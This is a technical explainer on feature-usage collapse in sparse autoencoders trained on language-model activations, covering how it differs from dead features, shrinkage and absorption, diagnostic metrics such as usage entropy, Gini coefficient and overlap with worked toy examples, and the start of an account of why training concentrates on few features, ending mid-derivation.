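# Entropy penalties and feature-usage collapse in sparse autoencoder training

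## What does it mean for all inputs to use the same few features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal activity of a larger one. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). The individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves, so an SAE rebuilds the whole vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. Researchers hope each direction stands for a concept a person could recognise. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation vector might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

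Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can lead to usage collapse, in which every input uses the same few features and the rest of the dictionary is unused. The usual sparsity figure does not reveal this failure. One proposed remedy is an entropy penalty, an extra term in the training loss that favours spreading activity over the whole dictionary. It helps to define usage collapse precisely before asking whether the penalty works, because writers on SAEs use overlapping names for several different faults.

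### The autoencoder and its two sparsity rules

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation vector $x$ (with $d$ numbers) into $m$ hidden units, and a decoder, which turns the hidden units back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

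ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a hidden unit with a negative score is off. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of unit $i$, and $z_i$ is the coefficient of that direction in the sum. The two $b$ vectors are learned offsets. A feature is a hidden unit together with its decoder direction, and it fires on an input when $z_i$ is above zero.

The reconstruction loss, the squared distance $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, does not by itself produce a sparse description. The dictionary is usually much wider than the activation vector, and reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active features approaches $d$, so a sparse autoencoder also needs a limit on how many features fire.

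The older method adds an L1 penalty, making the loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the activation sizes and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The TopK method, which Gao and colleagues took up from earlier work, keeps the $k$ largest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity term. For both methods, sparsity is usually reported as L0, the average number of features active per input. TopK fixes L0 at $k$ directly, whereas with L1 the trainer adjusts $\lambda$ until L0 is acceptable.

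L1 adds up the activations for a single input, and TopK ranks that input's scores. Neither calculation depends on which features other inputs use.

That omission matters because a dictionary is made wide so that different inputs can use different features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) assumes that a network could usefully represent far more concepts than it has neurons, and that many of these concepts occur only rarely. If this is right, a few active directions can describe any single input, but describing all inputs takes a very large number of them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same reason for making the hidden layer wider than the input. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

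A feature that fires on every input is also hard to interpret. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by collecting the inputs on which it fires and looking for what they share, but here those inputs are the whole dataset. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes a balance between two uninformative extremes, a feature that fires on many unrelated patterns and one that has memorised a single activation.

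### Two codes with the same L0

Take a dictionary of 8 features, with 2 active per input, and 4 inputs. Here are two ways of assigning features to inputs.

| Input | Active features, code A | Active features, code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 7, 8 |

Both codes have L0 = 2. Code A has collapsed and code B has not.

The firing frequency of a feature is the fraction of inputs on which it is active. In code A, features 1 and 2 have a firing frequency of 1 and the other six have 0. In code B, every feature has a firing frequency of 1/4. The frequencies add up to 2 in both codes because the sum of all firing frequencies always equals L0. So L0 fixes the total amount of firing but not how it is distributed over the dictionary.

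Eight features allow 28 different pairs. Code B uses four of these pairs, one per input, so the active pair is enough to identify the input. In code A, the active pair is the same for every input, and only the two activation sizes can vary. Every reconstruction is then the offset plus some amount of direction 1 and some amount of direction 2, so all reconstructions lie in a single plane. Similarly, a fully collapsed SAE with 32,768 features and $k = 32$ fits only 32 directions and leaves the other 32,736 features unused.

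Real SAEs with equal L0 also differ in how they spread their firing across features, though less starkly. *Features that Make a Difference* compared its proposed gradient-based SAEs with TopK SAEs and SAEs trained end to end, all on language models at L0 = 32. The median feature fired on 0.24% of tokens in the gradient-based SAEs, 0.43% in the TopK SAEs, and 1.10% in the end-to-end SAEs. The gradient-based SAEs had the lowest median but also more features that fired on over 10% of tokens. None of the three kinds looks collapsed.

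Something closer to collapse occurs in ordinary networks. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) tracked the hidden units of language models, without using an SAE. Over the course of training, the lowest layer came to use a much smaller set of units without a matching drop in the number active per token, so a per-token count would have missed most of the change.

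Code B uses every feature, but those features could still be the wrong ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that counts of features in use measure how much of the dictionary is active, and that whether the active features match anything in the model needs separate evaluation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated the problem on synthetic data, where they knew the true directions. They trained an SAE with L0 = 5 on inputs that contained 11 active concepts on average. Its features mixed several concepts together, and it reached a squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 had a higher error of 4.88. A reasonable L0 and a low reconstruction error can therefore accompany bad features even without collapse.

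### Sparse per input, or sparse over a lifetime

"Sparse" has two meanings here. Neuroscientists separate them as population sparseness, which concerns many units responding to one stimulus, and lifetime sparseness, which concerns one unit responding to many stimuli. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* measures both with a single formula, due to Vinje and Gallant:

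$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \sum_i \left(r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}.$$

The $r_i$ are the responses of $n$ units to one stimulus for population sparseness, and of one unit to $n$ stimuli for lifetime sparseness. A value near 0 means the response is dense, and a value near 1 means it is sparse.

If every active feature in codes A and B has activation 1, both codes have a population sparseness of 0.75/0.875, or about 0.86, because 2 of 8 features are active on each input. Their lifetime sparseness differs. In code A, feature 1 is equally active on all four inputs, so its lifetime sparseness is 0. In code B, it is active on only one of the four, so its lifetime sparseness is 1. A code has collapsed when its population sparseness is high but the features it uses have low lifetime sparseness.

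The formula gives 0/0 for the six silent features of code A. On a looser reading, they trivially meet the lifetime test's requirement that each feature describe only a few inputs, because they describe none. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) therefore lists another property besides the two kinds of sparsity, high dispersal, which requires all features to have about the same total activation. Dispersal is high when the variance of those totals is low. In code A the totals are 4, 4 and six zeros, with a variance of 3. In code B each total is 1, so the variance is 0.

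*Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) defines a sparse distributed representation as one in which all units help describe the data but very few are active on any one sample. By this definition, Code A is sparse but not distributed.

Lifetime sparsity can also fail when the whole dictionary is in use. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) describes a convolutional image autoencoder that keeps only the strongest position in each feature map. Activations are very sparse across positions, but every filter contributes to every image, so no filter is selective about images. This is not collapse, because usage is not concentrated in a small group of filters.

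### Faults that resemble collapse

A **dead feature** is one that has not fired over a long, specified window of inputs, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. They found up to 90% of features dead when they used no countermeasures, but only 7% in their largest SAE, which did use them. Collapse usually produces dead features, as in code A, but they also occur without collapse. For example, if the four inputs use the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (1, 3) and (2, 4), half the dictionary is dead, yet every input still has its own pair. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. Most of the dictionary was wasted, but 12 million live features still leave plenty of room for inputs to use different ones.

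When very few features stay alive, the two faults occur together, because the average firing frequency of the live features is L0 divided by their number. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 1,024 features on synthetic data whose underlying directions were very similar. Over 95% of the features died at typical sparsity levels, leaving at most 51. With 16 active per input, the true sparsity of the data, the average live feature would fire on at least 31% of inputs.

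An SAE could in principle have no dead features even if almost every input relies mainly on the same few, because a feature that fires once in a million tokens counts as alive under the 10-million-token rule.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Chaudhry and colleagues use "feature starvation" for dead features and, in places, "feature collapse" for what seems to be the same thing. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, instead use "dead" when describing usage collapse. They trained SAEs on GraphCast, DeepMind's weather-forecasting network, and report trouble controlling "dead" features in preliminary runs with an L1 penalty. They describe this as the case where "a small set of features activates for every example", which is usage collapse among the live features. In the next paragraph they define a dead feature in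 the ordinary way, as one absent from the top $k$ for the past 5,000,000 activation vectors. Their plots track the fraction of features alive in that sense, so they can't show how evenly usage was spread across the live features. The remark about the L1 runs is still useful as a direct report of collapse in an SAE, though it comes without usage figures.

**A few always-active features.** Suppose feature 1 fires on all four inputs, and each input also activates a different one of features 2, 3, 4 and 5. Feature 1 has a firing frequency of 1, as in code A, but the second feature still distinguishes the inputs. Trained SAEs often look like this. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in published SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. To test whether training had produced these features by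 accident, they removed the subspace the features span from the activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. Far fewer high-frequency features appeared, whereas removing the subspace of an equally large set of rarer features had no such effect. Some of the frequent features tracked position in the sentence or part of speech, which are relevant at nearly every token, and others were linked to how uncertain the model's next-token prediction was. Not all of them had a clear interpretation, but the experiment is good evidence that frequent firing can come from the model under study, so a high firing frequency in a few features doesn't prove collapse.

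**Shrinkage** occurs because the L1 penalty increases with the size of an activation. For one active feature with a decoder direction of length 1 and a true amount $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the activation is too small by $\lambda/2$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies this systematic underestimate as the clearest consequence of the penalty's bias. Gao and colleagues tested for it by freezing which features were active on each input and re-fitting only their sizes. The sizes tended to rise in L1 SAEs but not in TopK ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and found that L1 activations rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the reconstruction gap, while the average TopK activation did not change. The test corrects shrinkage without changing which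 features are active, so shrinkage is distinct from collapse. For example, if every activation in code B were multiplied by 0.8, the code would shrink but keep all four pairs.

In **absorption**, a feature fails to fire on some inputs where it should because a more specific feature fires instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Using one feature instead of two lowers L0 without making reconstruction worse.

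In Chanin and colleagues' toy model of absorption, a general concept was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific one, which never occurred without it, in 5%. The trained SAE's general feature fired only when the general concept appeared without the specific one, in 20% of inputs. Together the two features fired 0.25 times per input on average, instead of the 0.30 expected if each fired whenever its concept was present. Absorption moves firing from a general feature to a specific one, which is if anything the opposite of collapse, so usage figures can look healthy even when it occurs. The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

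## How can collapse be diagnosed from usage across samples?

To check a trained SAE for usage collapse, a researcher runs it on many inputs and records which features fire in a grid with one row per input and one column per feature. L0 is the average row total. Codes A and B have identical row totals, so they have the same L0. Most of the measures below use column totals instead, and one compares whole rows.

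The third case, code C, is the earlier example of an always-active feature with a changing partner. Its active pairs on the four inputs are (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4) and (1, 5), so L0 is again 2. Feature 1 is dense, meaning it fires on a large fraction of inputs, but the code has not fully collapsed, so a diagnosis should distinguish it from both A and B.

### Firing frequencies and their histogram

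Over $n$ inputs, the firing frequency of feature $i$ is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[z_i^{(t)} > 0\right],$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the feature fires on input $t$ and 0 if it does not. Frequencies within one dictionary can differ by factors of thousands, so researchers usually plot a histogram of $\log_{10} f_i$.

*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for modifying text so that it activates a chosen feature, excludes features that fire on more than 2% of tokens as extremely common and those that fire on less than 0.001% as too infrequent. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, it treats a frequency under 0.1% as low and one over 0.5% as high. For a set of wider SAEs on a Llama model, these two thresholds drop to 0.012% and 0.061%. Lower thresholds suit wider SAEs because the average firing frequency is L0 divided by the dictionary size $m$, so widening the dictionary at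 the same L0 moves the whole frequency histogram to the left.

The histogram can hide collapse in two ways. First, the logarithm of zero is undefined, so a plot may silently omit every feature that never fired. For code A, it would show only a spike at a frequency of 1, so the number of omitted features belongs beside the plot. Second, the bars count features, and a collapsed SAE uses very few of them. In a TopK SAE with 32,768 features and $k = 32$, at most 35 features can fire on over 90% of inputs, because the frequencies sum to 32. Those 35 could account for nearly all the firings and still form a bar too small to notice.

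Without a fixed $k$, the dense group can be much larger. The most extreme histogram in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) is for a JumpReLU SAE (which sets scores below a learned threshold to zero) on a Pythia language model, where 10.18% of features fire more than 90% of the time. This fault would also show up in L0, since those features alone bring L0 to over 9% of the dictionary size.

### Usage entropy and the effective number of features

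Dividing each firing frequency by the sum of all of them gives the usage share, $q_i = f_i/\sum_j f_j$. The shares sum to one, so they have a Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i,$$

which is highest when all shares are equal. A feature that never fires adds nothing to the sum. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is in bits and $2^H$ is the effective number of features (with natural logarithms it is $e^H$). This is the size of an evenly used dictionary that would have the same entropy.

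Code A has two shares of 1/2, so its entropy is 1 bit and it has 2 effective features. Code B has eight shares of 1/8, so its entropy is 3 bits and it has 8 effective features. In code C, feature 1 has a share of 1/2 and four other features have 1/8 each. Its entropy is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 2$ bits, so it has 4 effective features, although 5 features fire.

Usage entropy is easy to confuse with per-input entropy, which describes how one input's activation is spread over its active features. If the active features have equal activations, per-input entropy is 1 bit for every input in all three codes.

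The effective number is a standard measure in vector quantisation, where it is called perplexity. Vector quantisation replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, so exactly one entry is active at a time. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexity beside the utilisation rate, which is the fraction of entries that at least one vector selects. Utilisation is not enough on its own, because the two measures rank a pair of the paper's synthetic examples in opposite orders. These examples draw data vectors from one disk and codebook entries from another with the same centre. When the codebook's disk was smaller, one example had 93.3% of its entries in use but a perplexity of only 63.2. Entries near the rim of that disk are nearest to all the data outside it, so they take a large share of the assignments. When the codebook's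 disk was larger, another example had only 61.3% of its entries in use but a perplexity of 199.7.

Entropy treats every feature as distinct, so it can overstate how many different features an SAE uses. If two features have the same decoder direction and fire alternately, they count as two effective features. In TopK SAEs that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the most similar pair of decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 1.000.

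### The floor under normalised entropy

The maximum entropy is $\log m$, so researchers comparing dictionaries of different widths often report $H/\log m$. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) uses this normalised entropy for binary codes with exactly $k$ of $m$ bits active. Unlike the classical sparsity measures, it distinguishes a code that spreads its active bits from one that reuses the same few. Raising $m$ to the power of this score gives the effective number.

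Ramos and his co-authors describe a value close to 0 as the sign of concentrated firing. With more than one active bit, though, the value can't get close to 0. A feature fires at most once per input, so no usage share can exceed $1/k$. Each $-\log q_i$ is then at least $\log k$, and so is their weighted average $H$. If the same 16 of 1,024 features fire on every input, the normalised entropy is

$$\frac{\log 16}{\log 1024} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.4.$$

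The score is 0.4 even though the collapse is complete. For Code A, the lowest possible score is $\log 2/\log 8 = 1/3$. The same argument applies to an L1 SAE, with L0 in place of $k$. In vector quantisation, $k$ is 1, so the lowest possible score is 0.

Ramos and colleagues illustrate the measure with three usage profiles, each from 1,000 samples of a 1,024-bit code with 16 active bits. At a score of 0.601, a few bits fire far more often than the rest. Usage is much more even at 0.899 and almost flat at 0.998. The table lists these scores as effective numbers and in the rescaled form $(H - \log k)/(\log m - \log k)$, which is 0 at complete collapse and 1 at even use.

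| Normalised entropy | Effective number of bits, out of 1,024 | Rescaled from the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.400 (complete collapse) | 16 | 0 |
| 0.601 | 64 | 0.34 |
| 0.899 | 508 | 0.83 |
| 0.998 | 1,010 | just under 1 |

A score of 0.601 corresponds to about 6% of the bits, though it is easily misread as 60% use. Similarly, the normalised entropy of 0.755 that Chaudhry and colleagues measured in a TopK SAE means roughly 530 effective features out of 4,096. Effective numbers are harder to misread, and printing $k$ next to them as the lowest possible value helps.

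### Gini coefficient, Lorenz curve and top share

Economists' measures of inequality can also be applied to usage. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) use Lorenz curves for vector-quantised image autoencoders. They sort the codebook entries from least to most used and plot the cumulative share of assignments against the cumulative fraction of entries. If all entries are used equally, the curve follows the diagonal, and it falls further below the diagonal as usage becomes more concentrated. Code A's curve would stay at zero for the first three quarters of the dictionary and then rise in a straight line to one.

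The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. With the firing frequencies sorted from lowest to highest, Chaudhry and colleagues compute it as

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{m} i\, f_{(i)}}{m\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_{(i)}} - \frac{m+1}{m}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 for code B, 0.56 for code C and 0.75 for code A. The maximum for this $k$ and $m$ is 0.75, because a fully collapsed code has a Gini coefficient of $1 - k/m$.

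A published Gini coefficient may measure something other than feature usage. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning networks, applies an algebraically identical formula to individual activations, stacked into one long vector. A high value there means that few activations are large, a desirable result in that study. For codes A and B with equal activations, this calculation gives 0.75 in both cases because each grid has 8 ones among 32 entries. Before comparing two Gini coefficients, a reader needs to know whether each was calculated from column totals or single cells.

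The share held by the top 10% of features is easier to explain:

$$T_{10} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }10\%} q_i.$$

The share of total usage held by the most-used 10% of features is 10% when all features are used equally. Once usage is confined to a tenth of the dictionary or less, the share stays at 100% and can't show how much further usage has collapsed. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, it is 100% whether 32 features ever fire or 3,000 do.

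Any single summary statistic can hide the shape of the distribution. For example, a dictionary of 1,000 features in which 500 are dead and the other 500 fire equally often has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. So does a dictionary of the same size with no dead features in which 100 features account for 60% of the firings. Their effective numbers of features are also close, at 500 and about 470. Their Lorenz curves are visibly different, because only the first has a flat stretch at zero.

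Uniform usage is only a reference point for these metrics. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic-data benchmark, makes firing probabilities fall with rank as a power law by default, on the grounds that concept frequencies in natural data do the same. If 1,024 features had usage shares proportional to 1/rank, with 4 active per input, the Gini coefficient would be 0.73, the top 10% of features would account for about 69% of firings, and there would be about 180 effective features. An SAE that matched such data perfectly would have the same values.

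### Dead fraction over a window

The dead fraction is the proportion of features $i$ whose largest activation $M_i$ within a window of inputs is at or below a small threshold $\epsilon$. It is 75% for code A, 0% for code B, and 37.5% for code C. It does not measure differences among the live features.

The number of features counted as dead depends heavily on the length of the window. Chaudhry and colleagues use 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens. They also log the recovery rate, the proportion of features dead in one window that fire in the next. A high recovery rate suggests that the window was too short to catch rare features, or that training is reviving dead features. If the SAE is frozen, only the first explanation is possible.

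### Overlap between pairs of inputs

The last measure compares rows. If $S_s$ and $S_t$ are the sets of features active on two different inputs, the mean overlap is

$$O = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}\,|S_s \cap S_t|.$$

In code A, every pair of inputs shares both features, so the overlap is 1. The overlap is 0 in code B and 1/2 in code C, where any two inputs share only feature 1.

Over a large sample, the average overlap adds little information beyond the column totals. Two inputs drawn independently both activate feature $i$ with probability $f_i^2$, so their expected overlap is $\sum_i f_i^2/k$, which depends only on those totals. If all features are used equally often, this equals $k/m$, or 1.6% when each input activates 16 of 1,024 features. Code B's average is below the 1/4 this formula gives because it has only four inputs and the average excludes pairing an input with itself. Overlap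 is still worth computing because it directly measures whether different inputs use the same features.

Overlap is more informative when the inputs have labels. Ramos and colleagues define class overlap separation as the mean overlap between inputs of the same class minus the mean overlap between inputs of different classes. Both averages are needed alongside the difference because a collapsed code scores $1 - 1 = 0$, and a code that picks its features at random also scores about 0, with both averages near $k/m$.

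| Measure | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequencies | two at 1, six at 0 | eight at 1/4 | one at 1, four at 1/4, three at 0 |
| Usage entropy | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective number of features | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.75 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Share of the top 2 features | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Dead fraction | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
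| Mean overlap | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

### Errors that come from the sample

A sample that is too small can make a code look collapsed when it isn't. On the first input, all three codes have 2 effective features. After two inputs, code A still has 2, while code B has 4 and code C has 2.8. After all four inputs, A has 2, B has 8 and C has 4. Estimated entropy is biased downward because features that haven't fired yet get a share of zero, and because chance makes equally common features look unequal.

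When the dictionary is used evenly and each feature fires many times, the shortfall is about $(m-1)/(2nk)$ in natural-log units. In the binary-code examples, with 1,000 samples and 16 active bits, it is about 0.03. A perfectly even random code has an expected score of 0.995 on a sample of that size, so a score of 0.998 shows no detectable unevenness.

SAEs can be far from this comfortable range. Chaudhry and colleagues trained their Llama SAEs with 131,072 features on batches of 4,096 tokens. At $k = 32$, a batch averages exactly one firing per feature. Even if every feature were equally likely to fire, about 37% would be silent in a given batch, and the effective number of features computed from that batch would be about 74,000. They log the percentage of features silent within a batch, but warn that this figure is noisy and that rare features often look dead in it.

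Detecting rare features takes much more data than detecting average ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses batches of 32,768 tokens to train SAEs with 8,192 features. A feature that fires on 0.001% of tokens, the lower cut-off in *ContextBench*, has a 72% chance of not firing in a batch of that size. It would fire about 100 times in 10 million tokens.

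Copying a window from another kind of model is therefore risky. Reyhanian and Wiskott reset codebook entries that receive too few assignments over 10 batches, and a threshold of 2 worked best. Each of their images produces 4,096 assignments, one for each position in a 64 × 64 grid. If an SAE trainer applied the same rule to 10 batches of 32,768 tokens, about 16% of healthy features that fire on 0.001% of tokens would fall below the threshold by chance.

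These calculations assume that tokens are independent, but neighbouring tokens share a language, subject and style. One of the low-frequency features in *ContextBench* responds to Danish. Suppose that one passage in 10,000 is Danish and that such a feature fires on every token of it, so its firing frequency is 0.01%. The feature would not fire at all in about 4% of batches of 32,768 independently drawn tokens, compared with about 97% of batches made of 256 passages of 128 tokens. The number of different documents can therefore matter more than the number of tokens when estimating usage.

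A split-half check catches some cases of collapse. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares each feature's firing rate on two halves of the evaluation data, and counts a feature as alive if it fires on at least one held-out token. The number of features counted as alive therefore depends on how many tokens the researcher held out. Each document should be kept within one half, because firing rates will match too closely if the halves share documents.

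Counting firings also gives different results from summing activations. Chaudhry and colleagues describe some of their results as shares of "activation mass", but the formulas in their appendix use firing rates, which count a weak firing as much as a strong one. In code B, suppose feature 1 has an activation of 9 whenever it fires and every other active feature has an activation of 1. The effective number of features is still 8 when computed from firings, but it falls to 4.6 when computed from activation mass, because feature 1 accounts for 9/16 of the total.

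Chaudhry and colleagues also track an effective sample size, $(\sum_i a_i)^2/\sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is a running average of feature $i$'s activation. For the same example it is 2.9, because squaring gives more weight to the largest feature. Firing counts are the right measure of which features the SAE selects, while activation mass better indicates which features contribute most to the reconstruction. A large gap between the two measures is worth reporting.

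### Why pooled figures can mislead

An average over a model's layers can hide one that has collapsed. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, faced this problem in attention layers rather than sparse autoencoders. An attention layer compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others to decide which tokens to draw information from, and it does so in several parallel units called heads. Xie and colleagues kept only the largest coordinates of each query and key, by default 16 out of 128, and then checked whether any head used the same few coordinates all the time.

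They computed normalised entropy separately for every layer and head of the language model Qwen3-0.6B and displayed the values as a map. Query entropies ranged from 0.88 to 0.98, averaging 0.94, and key entropies from 0.85 to 0.97, averaging 0.93. With 16 of 128 coordinates active, the lowest possible value is 0.57. The lowest observed value, 0.85, corresponds to about 62 effective coordinates, so no head was near collapse. The average alone could not have shown this, because the model has 28 layers with 16 query heads each, and one fully collapsed head would have lowered the query average by less than 0.001.

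Xie and colleagues measured entropy on a pooled set of 200 samples, 50 each from scientific papers, computer code, legal texts and medical papers. Pooling sources can hide collapse within each one. Suppose every input from one source activates features 1 and 2, and every input from a second source activates features 3 and 4. The pooled entropy is 2 bits, the same as for code C, but the entropy within each source is 1 bit, which is complete collapse. The active features identify only the source. Class overlap separation would give this code a perfect score of 1, because the score is higher when inputs of the same class use the same features.

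Firing frequencies also depend on the mixture of data. In the same SAE, a feature that fires on 30% of tokens in one language and never in any other has an overall frequency of 3% if that language makes up 10% of the sample, and 0.3% if it makes up 1%. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) computes firing frequencies separately for each language.

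Normal feature usage also varies by layer. Sun and colleagues found features that promote or suppress next tokens beginning with a particular letter. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, 21 of these fired on more than 10% of tokens and made up a fifth of the layer's dense features. They were dense only in that layer. A rise in dense features from one layer to the next can therefore reflect a change in what the model computes.

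### An order for the checks

Usage collapse is a matter of degree, so the steps below diagnose it from a pattern across several measures rather than a single cut-off.

1. Freeze the SAE and record its firings on held-out inputs from many different documents. Confirm that the firing frequencies sum to L0. If they don't, the two calculations probably use different thresholds for what counts as firing.

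2. Compute the effective number of features on a quarter of the sample, on half of it and on all of it. If the number is still rising clearly, the sample is too small, and a low value is not yet evidence of collapse. Compare firing frequencies between two halves that share no documents.

3. Once the effective number has levelled off, compare it with L0, its lowest possible value, and compute the mean overlap. An effective number close to L0 together with an overlap close to 1 means that the SAE has collapsed.

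4. If the values are intermediate, set aside the dense features and repeat the calculation on the rest. For language-model SAEs, 10% of tokens is a common cut-off for "dense". In the toy codes, use half of the inputs. Code C loses feature 1 and keeps four equally used features with no overlap, whereas code A has nothing left. Also note how many firings per input remain. If dense features account for 3 of 32 firings, the SAE has a few dense features and is otherwise sound. If they account for 30 of 32, it has mostly collapsed, however evenly the other two are spread.

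5. Measure the dead fraction over at least 10 million tokens, then check in a second window whether the silent features recover. If many features stay silent but the live ones have low overlap and an effective number far above L0, the problem is ordinary dead features.

6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each layer and each data source, with enough inputs in every group to pass step 2. Low entropy and high overlap within every source, combined with healthy pooled figures, mean that the features separate the sources but not the inputs inside them.

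## Why does training settle on a few features?

An SAE starts with random encoder weights, so the features that fire on the first inputs are random. Randomness alone would make different features fire on different inputs. Usage collapses only if the same features score highest on nearly every input and the rest keep scoring lower as training continues.

### Only the features that fire learn

Silent features fail to catch up because no gradient reaches them. Let $w_i$ be row $i$ of the encoder, $d_i$ the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $r = x - \hat{x}$ the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct. For a feature that fires, the squared error $L$ has the gradients

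$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(d_i\cdot r)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,r.$$

Training moves the weights against these gradients. The encoder step raises the feature's score on inputs where adding more of its direction would reduce the error, and the decoder step turns the direction towards the part of the input that the reconstruction misses.

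If a feature does not fire on an input, its decoder and encoder gradients are both zero for that input. The decoder gradient is zero because $z_i = 0$. The encoder gradient is zero because a small change in the feature's score leaves $z_i$ at zero, whether ReLU removed the feature for scoring below zero or TopK removed it for ranking outside the top $k$. A feature that narrowly misses the top $k$ therefore gets no update from that input, even if its direction is exactly the one needed to reconstruct it.

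A feature that fires and reduces the error tends to score higher on the next similar input, so it fires and is updated again. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes this loop in an early TopK model of handwritten digits. With $k = 15$, the first passes through the data could assign individual hidden units to groups of images, much as k-means clustering does. Later passes reinforced the units already in use and did not adjust the others.

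The same loop can occur with no reconstruction loss to counteract it. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) studies a model with an encoder but no decoder. Each component's gradient equals its share of the input, which a softmax computes. A component with a slightly larger share therefore gets larger updates, which increase its share further. The model collapsed when Oursland trained it on this objective alone.

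Reconstruction weakens the loop in an SAE. The factor $d_i \cdot r$ shrinks as a feature removes the error along its own direction, so a feature that already reconstructs that direction well gets little further reinforcement. The k-means comparison also suggests that different features would win for different groups of inputs, which would look like code B with many dead features added. So the loop explains why silent features stay silent, but not why every input would use the same active ones.

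### A component that every input shares

A large component common to all inputs can give the same features the highest scores everywhere. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split each activation vector into the mean $\mu$ over all inputs and a remainder. With the offsets at zero, as at the start of training, a feature's score is

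$$w_i \cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

Only the last term depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is close to 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate adds about 10 to a feature's pre-activation on every input, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10. If the weight vectors have length 1, the other coordinates usually change the total by only 1 or 2. Under ReLU, the feature with the positive weight therefore fires on every input, and the one with the negative weight never fires.

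The severity of the problem depends on $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. With random encoder weights, the constant terms differ between features about $\gamma$ times as much as any one feature's varying term changes between inputs. When $\gamma$ is large, TopK therefore selects almost the same $k$ features on every input, which is code A, even before the first training step.

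Simon and colleagues derive the fraction of features that never fire on $N$ inputs. A feature survives if, on at least one input, its varying term lifts it over the bar set by the $k$ largest constant terms. The largest of $N$ normal draws is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so

$$P(\text{never fires}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right).$$

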